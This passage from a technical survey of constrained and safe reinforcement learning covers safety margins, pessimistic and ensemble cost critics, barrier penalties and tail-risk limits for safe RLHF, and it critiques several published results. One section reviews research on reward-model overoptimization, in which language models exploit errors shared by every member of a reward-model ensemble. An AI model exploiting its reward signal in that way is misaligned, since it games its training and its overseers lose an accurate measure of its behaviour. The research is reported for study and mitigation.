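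The simplest approach is to train under a stricter limit than the one that must hold. Suppose the delivery robot's estimated cost is always 0.5 too low. With a training limit of 2.5, the robot settles at a speed of 3, where $x - 0.5 = 2.5$. The margin cancels the error, and the robot earns the full reward of 21. But if the estimate is correct, the same margin slows the robot to 2.5 and lowers its reward to 18.75. If the estimate is 1 too low, the robot drives at 3.5 and still breaks the limit.

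In this example, an unnecessary margin of $m$ lowers the reward by $4m + m^2$. The 4 is the multiplier at the limit, and the squared term appears because each further unit of tightening lowers the reward by more than the last. A margin therefore sacrifices little reward where allowing extra cost would add little. With a limit of 4.9, the multiplier is only 0.2, and a margin of 0.5 lowers the reward of 24.99 by 0.35.

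The same contrast appears in Spoor and colleagues' simulated robots. A tighter limit substantially reduced performance on the goal task but did not reduce it on Hopper.

### Sizing a margin from the possible error

A margin has to be at least as large as the amount by which the estimate can be too low. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. For one policy chosen before anyone looks at the estimates, a margin of 3.3 is enough 95% of the time. But training selects policies with low estimates, so the margin has to cover all the candidates at once. For the same 95% coverage, the margin has to be 5.1 for ten independent candidates and 6.6 for a hundred.

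Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, derive such margins for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their learner starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or where each action leads. If it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at a given step $n$ times, it raises the average cost observed there, $\hat c$, to

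$$\hat c(s,a) + (1 + H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $Z$ is a logarithmic term that depends on the required confidence. The factor $H|S|$ appears because a mistake about where an action leads can affect the cost of every later step.

Among the policies whose total raised cost is within the limit, the learner runs the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With a probability set by the designer, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit from the first episode on, though single episodes can still exceed the limit.

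This guarantee requires a policy that is already known to be strictly safe. For the case where the designer knows only that such a policy exists and what its safety cost is, Liu and colleagues tighten the limit by an amount $\epsilon_k$ in episode $k$. This margin shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Over $K$ episodes, the estimation errors and the margins both add up to amounts proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, so the margins can cancel the errors. The total violation then stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts. But episodes under the limit count as negative in this total, so they can offset dangerous ones.

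They also bound the reward lost to the margin by mixing policies. If a safe policy has cost $c_0$, running it in a fraction $\epsilon/(d - c_0)$ of episodes and the best permitted policy in the rest lowers the average cost by $\epsilon$. For the delivery robot, with a safe speed of 2 and a margin of 0.5, that fraction is one half. The loss is therefore at most half the difference between the two policies' rewards, 21 and 16, or 2.5. The actual loss is 2.25.

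The formula for $\epsilon_k$ shows how a margin should shrink, but the margins it gives are too large to use. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a 5% chance of failure, the first margin is about 88,000, although no episode can cost more than 10. The margin takes about 20 billion episodes to fall to 1.

### When no policy meets the tightened limit

In the toy problem, the margin stays above 10 for about 170 million episodes, during which no policy can meet the tightened limit. If a safe policy is available, the first algorithm of Liu and colleagues runs it until the policy's raised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. By then, policies close to the safe one also qualify, and the search for reward can begin. Their second algorithm uses the Lagrangian, which has a best policy for every multiplier even if no policy satisfies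 the constraint. The multiplier keeps growing and pushes the policy towards low cost.

A training limit that is impossible to meet can keep affecting the policy after the limit is relaxed. With a margin of 4, the delivery robot's training limit is −1. The robot stops once the multiplier reaches 10, but the multiplier keeps rising because even a cost of 0 exceeds −1. If the margin later shrinks to 0.5, the robot stays still until the multiplier falls back below 10.

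### Margins that follow disagreement

A fixed margin is the same everywhere, but a critic's errors are usually larger where it has little data. Wu and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by training several cost critics and measuring how much their predictions differ. With $E$ critics, the pessimistic estimate is

$$Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar Q_C(s,a) + k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(Q_C^i(s,a) - \bar Q_C(s,a)\big)^2},$$

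where $\bar Q_C$ is their mean prediction and the root is their standard deviation. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) If four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 26, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 2.24. The estimate is 24.1 for $k = 0.5$ and 27.5 for $k = 2$, so under a limit of 25 the choice of $k$ decides whether the action looks permitted.

Their algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), uses this estimate to improve the policy and update the multiplier. It also includes the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty, which keeps the policy from swinging widely. A steadier policy collects most of its data near the solution, so the critics' predictions there converge and the margin shrinks. The policy can then move towards the true limit and collect data there too.

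In tests on Hopper and a button-pressing task, the critics' standard deviation fell towards zero and the pessimistic estimate approached the measured cost. Pessimism alone, even with a much larger $k$, led to more violations and wider swings than both parts of CAL together with $k = 0.5$.

A higher $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too high a value limited the reward. Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 on every task except a box-pushing one, where they set it to 0.8. They trained four critics for the running tasks and six for navigation. Adding critics generally lowered the cost, mainly on the hardest button task, but the results weren't very sensitive to the number of critics.

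They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. The reward was the advertisers' total payments, and the constraints required each advertiser to reach a target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, so an unsafe policy would have stayed in use for days. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks.

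In the fourth week, CAL brought in the highest payments, 226 on a rescaled measure compared with 96 for the best competitor. It also had the lowest violation rate, at 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. Results in the third week were similar. Improving both reward and violations is good evidence for the method, but the violation rate remained high, and the violations were missed commercial targets, which are a milder harm than people usually associate with "safety".

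### Tuning the penalty from real cost

CAL keeps $k$ fixed, and a suitable value may be hard to guess. The Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP) of Ma and colleagues adjusts the degree of pessimism during training. The policy plans inside a learned simulator, where each predicted cost $c(s,a)$ becomes

$$c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ measures the simulator's uncertainty. In a small grid world it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts how often the robot has tried that action in that state. After each round in the real environment, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates

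$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

If the delivery robot's estimate is 0.5 too low and its uncertainty is 1 at every speed, it settles at a speed of $3.5 - \kappa$. The update raises $\kappa$ while the speed exceeds 3, so $\kappa$ stops rising at exactly 0.5. The update therefore finds the right margin without anyone knowing the error, but it returns the policy to the true limit and leaves no slack for later changes.

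This penalty can discourage an unsafe action whose learned cost is zero, which raising the multiplier can't do. Raising $\kappa$ makes the action less attractive as long as the simulator's uncertainty is higher for it than for the safe alternative.

Ma and colleagues also derive a penalty that guarantees safety with high probability, but they warn that it can be so large that no policy is permitted. Their grid world has 64 cells with four actions each. If the robot tried every action in every cell equally often, each would have about 59 trials by the end of the run. At 95% confidence, the formula would then give an uncertainty of 1.16, which already exceeds the cost limit of 0.1 before it is multiplied by a bound on future cost.

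The adjustable version worked much better. Across 100 random grid worlds, CAP came close to the best possible reward and never ran a policy that exceeded the limit. With $\kappa$ fixed at zero, the agent reached the best reward but had the most violations during training. Fixed values between 0.01 and 0.1 met the limit on average, but violations kept accumulating because the same value was too small for some worlds and needlessly large for others.

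### Remembering where harm occurred

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), the method of Gao and colleagues, raises the estimated cost near places where the robot has already come to harm. It stores recently visited states that had a positive cost. For a new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra cost from their distances $\ell_i$:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2 + 0.001}}.$$

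Ten stored states at a distance of 0.03 give an extra cost of 2.3, while ten at a distance of 1 give 0.1. The critic's training target includes this extra cost, rescaled and weighted by $\beta$.

The weight depends on the critic's measured error $\epsilon_n$, which is its prediction minus the discounted cost of real episodes:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \gamma^n\Big(\beta - \frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big).$$

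If the critic underestimates the cost, $\epsilon_n$ is negative and raises the weight. The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the extra cost fade over time so that the critic can converge to the true cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no measured error, $\beta$ falls to about 1% of its starting value within 30 updates. After 500 updates, $\gamma^n$ is 0.007, so a new underestimate would hardly raise the weight.

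Gao and colleagues compared MICE with four other methods on four navigation and four running tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and six runs each. During navigation training, MICE violated the limit much less than the other methods, with similar or better returns. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout. The error in its critics' estimates approached zero, while the other methods' critics kept underestimating costs.

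In a further test, they replaced MICE's memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three lowered the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did. A constant raises the estimate equally everywhere, so it gives the policy no information about which places to avoid. This suggests that MICE helps because of where it adds cost, and not only because it adds a large margin.

The memory can't include hazards that the robot has never met, and because it holds states from the most recent policy, it may lose hazards that the robot has learned to avoid. Choosing which states to store also requires an accurate cost signal. For noisy signals, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states with a high expected future cost, but if the critic that estimates this cost underestimates the danger of some states, the memory will miss those states too.

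### A cautious policy with a bolder explorer

Li, Kooij and Spaan separate the policy being trained from the one that collects data. Their method, Constrained Optimistic Exploration Q-learning (COX-Q), shifts the policy's actions during data collection towards those that might earn more reward. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the shift must not lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost. The estimates used for the shift are optimistic, with reward at the top of its uncertainty range and cost at the bottom.

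COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and each unit of movement in the chosen direction adds 4 to the predicted cost, the explorer may move at most half a unit. A second rule shortens the steps further if the costs in recently collected data are too high. Both rules use learned or recent costs, so they offer little protection early in training, when the critics underestimate costs.

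The policy itself trains on pessimistic cost estimates. Each critic predicts a range of possible future costs instead of a single average, and COX-Q pools these predictions and discards the lowest ones. If the pooled values are 0, 0, 2, 6 and 12, their mean is 4, but without the two zeros it is 6.7. Unlike CAL's adjustment, this one doesn't vanish when the critics agree. On the navigation tasks, costs and large rewards were rare, so discarding values could slow learning. Li, Kooij and Spaan therefore kept all the values for those tasks and used an upper bound on cost.

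### Penalties that start before the limit

A *barrier penalty* grows as the policy approaches the limit, so it doesn't have to wait for violations to accumulate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract the following from the reward, where $g$ is the estimated cost minus the limit:

$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2}, \\[4pt] \tau g - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

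The slope of the penalty acts as the weight on cost. It is $1/(\tau|g|)$ inside the limit and rises to a maximum of $\tau$ just before the limit.

For the delivery robot, $\tau = 5$ gives a speed of 2.95, slightly inside the limit of 3. The lost reward is 0.198, just under the paper's bound for one constraint, $1/\tau = 0.2$. With $\tau = 2$, the multiplier can never exceed 2, which is too low to hold the robot at the limit, so it drives at 4. $\tau$ therefore has to be larger than the correct multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

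The barrier leaves a larger gap when slowing down sacrifices little reward. This is the case with the limit at 4.9, where $\tau = 5$ gives a speed of 4.63. But the gap does not depend on how wrong the estimate is. If the estimated cost is 0.5 too low and the limit is 3, the robot drives at 3.44. A barrier can reduce overshoot, but it does little to correct a biased cost estimate.

Yang and colleagues overstate how much their method differs from Lagrangian methods. A positive Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost even while the policy is within the limit, but they describe the penalty as absent there. They also state that their method's total violation is always lower than a Lagrangian method's, and that the gap grows without bound. This can't be true in general. A delivery robot with a limit of 6, for example, never exceeds it under either method, so both total violations are zero.

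*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) uses a smoother penalty, replacing the sharp corner at the limit with the curve $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta g})$. A small penalty therefore applies inside the permitted region, and a lower $\beta$ extends it further from the limit. The penalty's strength rises after violations, much like a multiplier.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement between critics reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each critic's error is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all critics and $e_i$ is its own. Adding more critics averages out the $e_i$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, and the standard deviation of their predictions measures only the spread of the $e_i$. If the critics underestimate a cost by 5 on average and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, CAL's usual $k$ of 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the estimate, and covering the error would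 take a $k$ of 10.

CAL's critics are likely to share errors because they have the same architecture, train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights. Early in training on the button task, their pessimistic estimate was not above the measured cost, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costly steps. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge a related weakness in COX-Q, where pooling the predictions gives all critics similar updates and can suppress disagreement about unfamiliar actions.

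Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models for language. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found no over-optimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt when they scored each answer by the lowest reward in the ensemble, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The plain mean led to over-optimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

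*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, and both kinds outperformed single models. However, language models learned to exploit some errors because every member of the ensemble made them.

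*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result with a proof that, as an ensemble grows, its optimal policy converges to the optimal policy for the average reward model. That policy is optimal for the true reward if the models' errors cancel, but for a biased reward if the models share a bias.

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which also lists methods that need only a single model. To save memory, some researchers attach several small output layers, called heads, to one shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model achieved a similar true reward to three separate models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter model as a proxy for the true reward. This may mean that heads provide the benefits of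 an ensemble with less memory, or that the separate models were already so alike that keeping three full copies added little.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten heads on a shared two-billion-parameter model. The heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, about 2,000 each. They can weigh the shared model's features differently, but none of them can detect a kind of harm that the model doesn't represent at all.

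Using more varied models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen language models answered multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. These results come from legal questions rather than safety scores, but they show that agreement between models can be misleading.

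The reward-model experiments also don't test the overall level of the scores, which matters for a cost limit but not for ranking responses. Cost models trained on the same labels may share an offset, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### When caution prevents learning

Pessimism can also keep a wrong estimate from ever improving. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a robot has tried a shortcut once. The critics' mean prediction is 23, and their standard deviation is 5, falling as the inverse square root of the number of tries. With $k = 0.5$, the pessimistic estimate is 25.5, so the robot avoids the shortcut. A second try with the same result would lower the estimate to 24.8 and make the shortcut permissible, but the robot never makes that try, so the estimate stays at 25.5.

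New data tends to correct underestimates, but an overestimate like this one can persist unnoticed and cost reward for the whole run.

In the larger tests of CAP, a fixed $\kappa$ of 10 stopped the policy from learning its task on HalfCheetah and a car-racing game. Fixed values of 0 and 0.1 often led to violations. CAP's own update avoids a permanent standstill by lowering $\kappa$ whenever the real cost is under the limit. Liu and colleagues instead add a large bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, which draws the policy towards them once they qualify as safe. COX-Q uses a separate, more optimistic explorer.

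### Comparisons at equal reward

Any method can reduce harm by giving up reward, and a plain multiplier with a stricter limit does this without added complexity. A pessimistic method is worth its complexity only if it achieves a lower cost at the same reward, or more reward at the same cost. Apart from the added constants in the MICE study, these experiments don't compare pessimism with a deliberately tightened limit, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether pessimism meets this standard.

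CAP passes one such test. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 152, it reached a return of 1,456 after 100 training episodes, of which 1.7 on average broke the limit. PPO-Lagrangian needed 1,000 episodes to reach a return of 1,437, and 108 of them broke the limit, about six times CAP's rate. Part of CAP's advantage comes from planning in a learned simulator, which needs less data. But the same planner without the penalty had many more violations, so the penalty clearly helped.

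The gain was smaller in the racing game, where the limit was zero and any skid counted as a violation. CAP earned a reward of 21.7 and broke the limit in 93 of 200 episodes, or 47%. FOCOPS, a competing method, earned 23.4 after 1,000 episodes and broke the limit in 58% of them. CAP learned the task with far fewer violations in total, but its rate per episode was only slightly lower.

The barrier penalty of Yang and colleagues also did well on four running tasks. The table gives average return and average cost over six runs, next to the highest return among six competitors that kept their average cost within the limit:

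| Task and limit | Barrier penalty | Best competitor within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,342 / 239 | 1,150 / 249 |
| Walker2d, 333 | 3,572 / 313 | 2,785 / 295 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,752 / 449 | 3,469 / 460 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,747 / 432 | 3,373 / 449 |

On three tasks the method had both a higher return and a lower cost, so a simple trade-off between the two can't explain the result. The barrier may not account for all of the improvement, though. The method also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, and IPO, an older barrier method in the same comparison, exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

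The results for P2BPO are less impressive. Dey and colleagues report that it earned the highest reward within the cost limit on seven of eight tasks, but its lead over PPO-Lagrangian was sometimes tiny, such as 992 to 983 on Ant. On the simple robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a higher reward (15 to 12) at a lower cost (20 to 27). On the car's button task, the best reward within the limit was −0.2, so no method that met the limit had learned the task.

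COX-Q has the clearest evidence that caution can masquerade as safety. Li, Kooij and Spaan trained simulated cars in three traffic scenarios and tested each policy for 2,000 episodes. They compared COX-Q with CAL and with ORAC, which explores optimistically without controlling the cost of exploration. Each cell gives test collisions, test episodes that ran out of time, and unsafe events during training:

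| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 / 1 / 1,544 | 97 / 887 / 3,215 | 99 / 0 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 / 1 / 739 | 18 / 12 / 3,589 | 12 / 0 / 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 / 17 / 1,675 | 28 / 86 / 3,837 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

When overtaking, ORAC and COX-Q had almost the same number of collisions, but ORAC failed to reach its goal in time in 44% of episodes. COX-Q's advantage there is large enough to take seriously. At the intersection, the methods differed by only a few collisions, which could be due to chance because each method was trained only once.

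In all three scenarios, COX-Q's final policies had fewer collisions than CAL's, but COX-Q caused more unsafe events during training. Which method is safer therefore depends on whether training takes place in a simulator or on a road. Neither method came close to meeting the safety cost limit of 0.01. Each collision had a safety cost of 10, so the limit allows about one collision in 1,000 episodes. Even at the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and drove off the road twice in 2,000 episodes, about seven times the permitted rate.

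## Limits on the frequency and severity of bad outcomes

Margins and pessimistic estimates help keep the true average cost within its limit. But a limit on the average lets very safe cases offset dangerous ones. Suppose a language model gives ten responses, and a cost model scores nine of them at −1 (safe) and one at +9 (unsafe). The average is 0, so the policy meets a cost limit of 0 and the multiplier doesn't rise.

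Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for when very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average cost. It is worst when costs can be negative. A count of hazard steps can't be negative, so an average of 25 means that at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. Negative costs remove that bound. A policy could have a cost of +1 on 99% of its responses and −99 on the rest, and still average 0.

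### Four alternatives to an average limit

Let $C$ be the cost of a single response or episode. A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$P(C > \tau) \le \varepsilon.$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(u)\,du = \min_\eta \Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C - \eta)\big]\Big).$$

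Here $Q_C(u)$ is the quantile function, so 90% of cases have a cost of at most $Q_C(0.9)$. The second form is convenient for training because it needs no sorting.

A *limit on every case* requires $C \le \tau$ for each prompt and response. *First-order stochastic dominance* requires $Q_\pi(u) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ for every $u$, so the new policy's cost must be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile.

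The table applies these measures to three policies with the same average:

| Ten responses | Average | Share above 0 | Mean of the worst 20% | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at −1, one at +9 | 0 | 10% | 4 | 9 |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten at 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The top policy satisfies a chance constraint that allows up to 10% of responses to have a cost above 0, but the middle policy violates it. The top policy would still satisfy this constraint if its bad response had a cost of 900. A limit of 1 on the mean cost of the worst fifth of responses rules out the top policy and allows the middle one. If the bottom policy is the reference, neither of the others dominates it, because each has at least one response with a higher cost.

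Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint. If the worst 5% of cases average at most $\tau$, no more than 5% of all cases can exceed $\tau$. The reverse is false, so the CVaR limit is stricter and usually reduces reward more.

### Stopping safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng, Guo and colleagues, replaces each cost by $\max(0, C)$ before averaging:

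$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda \max(0, C)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. For the policy with one response at +9, the penalized average is 0.9 instead of 0. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also takes a maximum with zero, but only after averaging, so this policy would receive no penalty.

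In each batch, training uses only the reward for safe responses and the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost for unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ grows with the average of $\max(0, C)$, where $C$ is the cost. This average is never negative, so $\lambda$ can't fall and needs a cap. The usual duality theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a policy that brings the average strictly below the limit, which is zero here.

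Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model and training | Safe, by the cost model | Average cost | Change in reward | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | 44.0% | 6.2 | – | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | −12.5 | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | −13.9 | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, original | 41.6% | 7.5 | – | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | −6.9 | −1.20 | 45.9% |
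| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | 91.5% | −12.4 | +0.16 | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's average cost almost 7 points under the limit, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe. In another run, the starting model already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training that model with an average limit didn't reduce the number of unsafe responses, but training it with RePO did.

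RePO also lowered the average cost, though, so a stricter average limit might have produced some of the same improvement. The evaluation used the same cost model as training. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

Hounie and colleagues tested a stricter average limit on their search-ranking task, but the largest violations remained. Their method instead limits each training example separately. In a safety experiment, it required a seven-billion-parameter model to keep the probability of refusal above a set level on each harmful prompt and below a set level on each harmless one. On test data, the worst 5% of violations averaged 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. The model refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit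 lowered the win rate by 9%.

A limit on every example can be impossible to meet for those that are mislabelled or very hard. Hounie and colleagues therefore let each example exceed its limit by some amount $u$, and add a penalty of $\beta u^2$ to the objective. In the safety experiment, the share of harmless responses was 96% with strict limits, 77% at $\beta = 20$ and 60% at $\beta = 10$, but the looser limits kept the model closer to the original. The value of $\beta$ therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as the limit itself.

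### Limits on how often harm occurs

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a chance constraint to protect a model's safety training while it learns a new task. They take 5,000 prompts with safe answers and measure the increase $\Delta$ in the model's loss on each answer after fine-tuning. A higher loss means the answer has become less likely. The constraint allows $\Delta$ to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the answers.

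A tiny change in the policy usually leaves the number of violations the same, so counting gives training no direction. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ 1 + 10\,(\Delta_i - 0.1)\big) \le 0.05.$$

With these numbers, each term simplifies to $10\max(0, \Delta_i)$, so an answer with an increase of 0.5 counts as five violations. The average of $\max(0, \Delta_i)$ can be at most 0.005. Setting $\eta = 0$ in the CVaR formula shows that the worst 5% of increases then average at most $0.005/0.05 = 0.1$. In practice, the constraint limits severity and is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces.

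Whenever an ordinary fine-tuning step would push the model towards a violation too quickly, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents it, without using a multiplier. Small batches make the measured constraint noisy, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest leaving a buffer below the limit.

The tests used fine-tuning data in which a third or more of the examples were harmful, with 1,000 or fewer ordinary examples per task. With school maths as the new task, ordinary fine-tuning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of harmful responses from 35% to 64%, compared with 36% under the constraint. But maths accuracy reached only 27% with the constraint, against 63% without it. On a sentiment task, the constraint lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

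The 5% in the constraint refers to deterioration from the starting model, not to the share of responses that are harmful. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that started with 79% harmful responses stayed at about that level. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful responses stayed near its starting value, but the 90th percentile of the estimated probability of harm rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86.

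In control, a chance constraint often covers a whole period. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, trained a simulated car to follow another closely. The car had to stay more than 2 metres behind the other for all of the next 40 steps, with a probability of at least 90% in one test and 99.9% in another.

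A multiplier on a probability constraint rises much faster than it falls. Under the 99.9% limit, a policy that is safe half the time adds 0.499 to the accumulated violation in one update. A perfectly safe policy subtracts only 0.001 per update, so it takes 499 updates to undo that increase. During those updates, the penalty is far too high and the car drives much too cautiously.

The proposed remedy stops the accumulation while the violation is above 0.2 and slows it between 0.05 and 0.2. A proportional term, as in PID control, handles large violations. This method met both limits without oscillating, while pure penalties met neither and the plain multiplier oscillated under the 90% limit. Across thirteen settings of the gains and the slowdown, the probability of safety under the 90% limit ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, so the method still tended to end at the limit and sometimes just below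 it.

### Limits on the worst share of cases

To limit CVaR in every state, an algorithm needs a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost. Such a critic doesn't limit the tail by itself. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) train one that gives a probability for each range of future cost, but they use only its mean in the constraint. They use the distribution to estimate that mean more accurately.

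Their robot also explores cautiously by sampling several actions and taking the one with the lowest predicted cost. Sampling ten actions instead of one reduced violations during training from 109 to 60. Adding a term to the critic's loss that raises the predicted cost of the policy's own actions reduced them further, to 20. In the final tests, most episodes stayed within the limit, while about half exceeded it under standard Lagrangian methods. A competing method that did limit CVaR also had few violations but earned much less reward.

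Tetteh and Fleming examined when such limits work. For standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had safety costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. They then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs on two of these tasks. One family used a critic that predicts quantiles of future cost, and another kept the policy informed of its remaining cost allowance. In all four, the return collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. On the goal task, the worst tenth still had an average cost above about 130, under a limit of 25.

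On simulated running tasks, CVaR penalties and ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter average limit both brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit without greatly reducing return. Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a runner can usually produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, whereas in their navigation runs the safe episodes were rare or earned little. This seems plausible, and it would also explain why a stricter average limit was enough here but not in the search-ranking experiment. If a policy can't perform the task safely in some layouts, changing how the constraint summarizes cost won't help.

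### Improving on a reference policy

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim for stochastic dominance over the original language model. Exact dominance is hard to enforce, so they require a minimum total improvement $\kappa$ across the quantiles:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u)\big)\,du \ge \kappa.$$

They acknowledge that this doesn't certify dominance. The integral includes only the quantiles where the new policy has lower costs. If the reference always has a cost of 0, the policy with nine responses at −1 and one at +9 gets credit for an improvement of 0.9, although its average cost is the same and its worst response is much worse.

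This constraint is weaker than an average limit. Ignoring the negative differences can only raise the integral, so any policy whose average cost is $\kappa$ below the reference's meets the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues expect the ignored part to shrink towards zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require this.

The weighted version is more useful because it can require the improvement to come from the worst responses. It multiplies the difference at each quantile by a weight $w(u)$, and putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives a CVaR-like constraint.

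The results on a three-billion-parameter model fit this analysis. According to the cost model, 93% of responses were safe under Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR model had fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so it did less to make safe responses even safer. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons. Its advantage on unfamiliar prompts was small. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR model's responses 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's 25% of the time, and the rest were ties.

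### Rare events give noisy estimates

A limit on the tail of the cost distribution depends on estimates from a small part of the data. For normally distributed costs and large samples, the estimated mean of the worst tenth has about 1.9 times the standard error of the overall mean, so it takes 3.7 times as many cases to reach the same precision. For the worst hundredth, it takes 21 times as many. Costs with heavier tails require even more cases.

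Counting violations has the same problem. Peng, Duan and colleagues simulate 4,096 trajectories per update. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, they would see about four failures per update, give or take two, so the measured rate is often off by half. 100 episodes on a physical robot would usually include no failures.

This noise directly affects the multiplier. In one of their failed families, Tetteh and Fleming updated the multiplier using the worst tenth of the last ten training episodes, which is a single episode. They also compared versions on the Ant running task, with one run per version, and found that a multiplier that reacted to measured cost was unstable. They therefore fixed the multiplier for each task in their main CVaR method. A fixed multiplier avoids the noise, but someone has to find the right value.

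Tangri and Calliess avoid tail estimates by using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all episodes. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceeds the limit $\ell$ if

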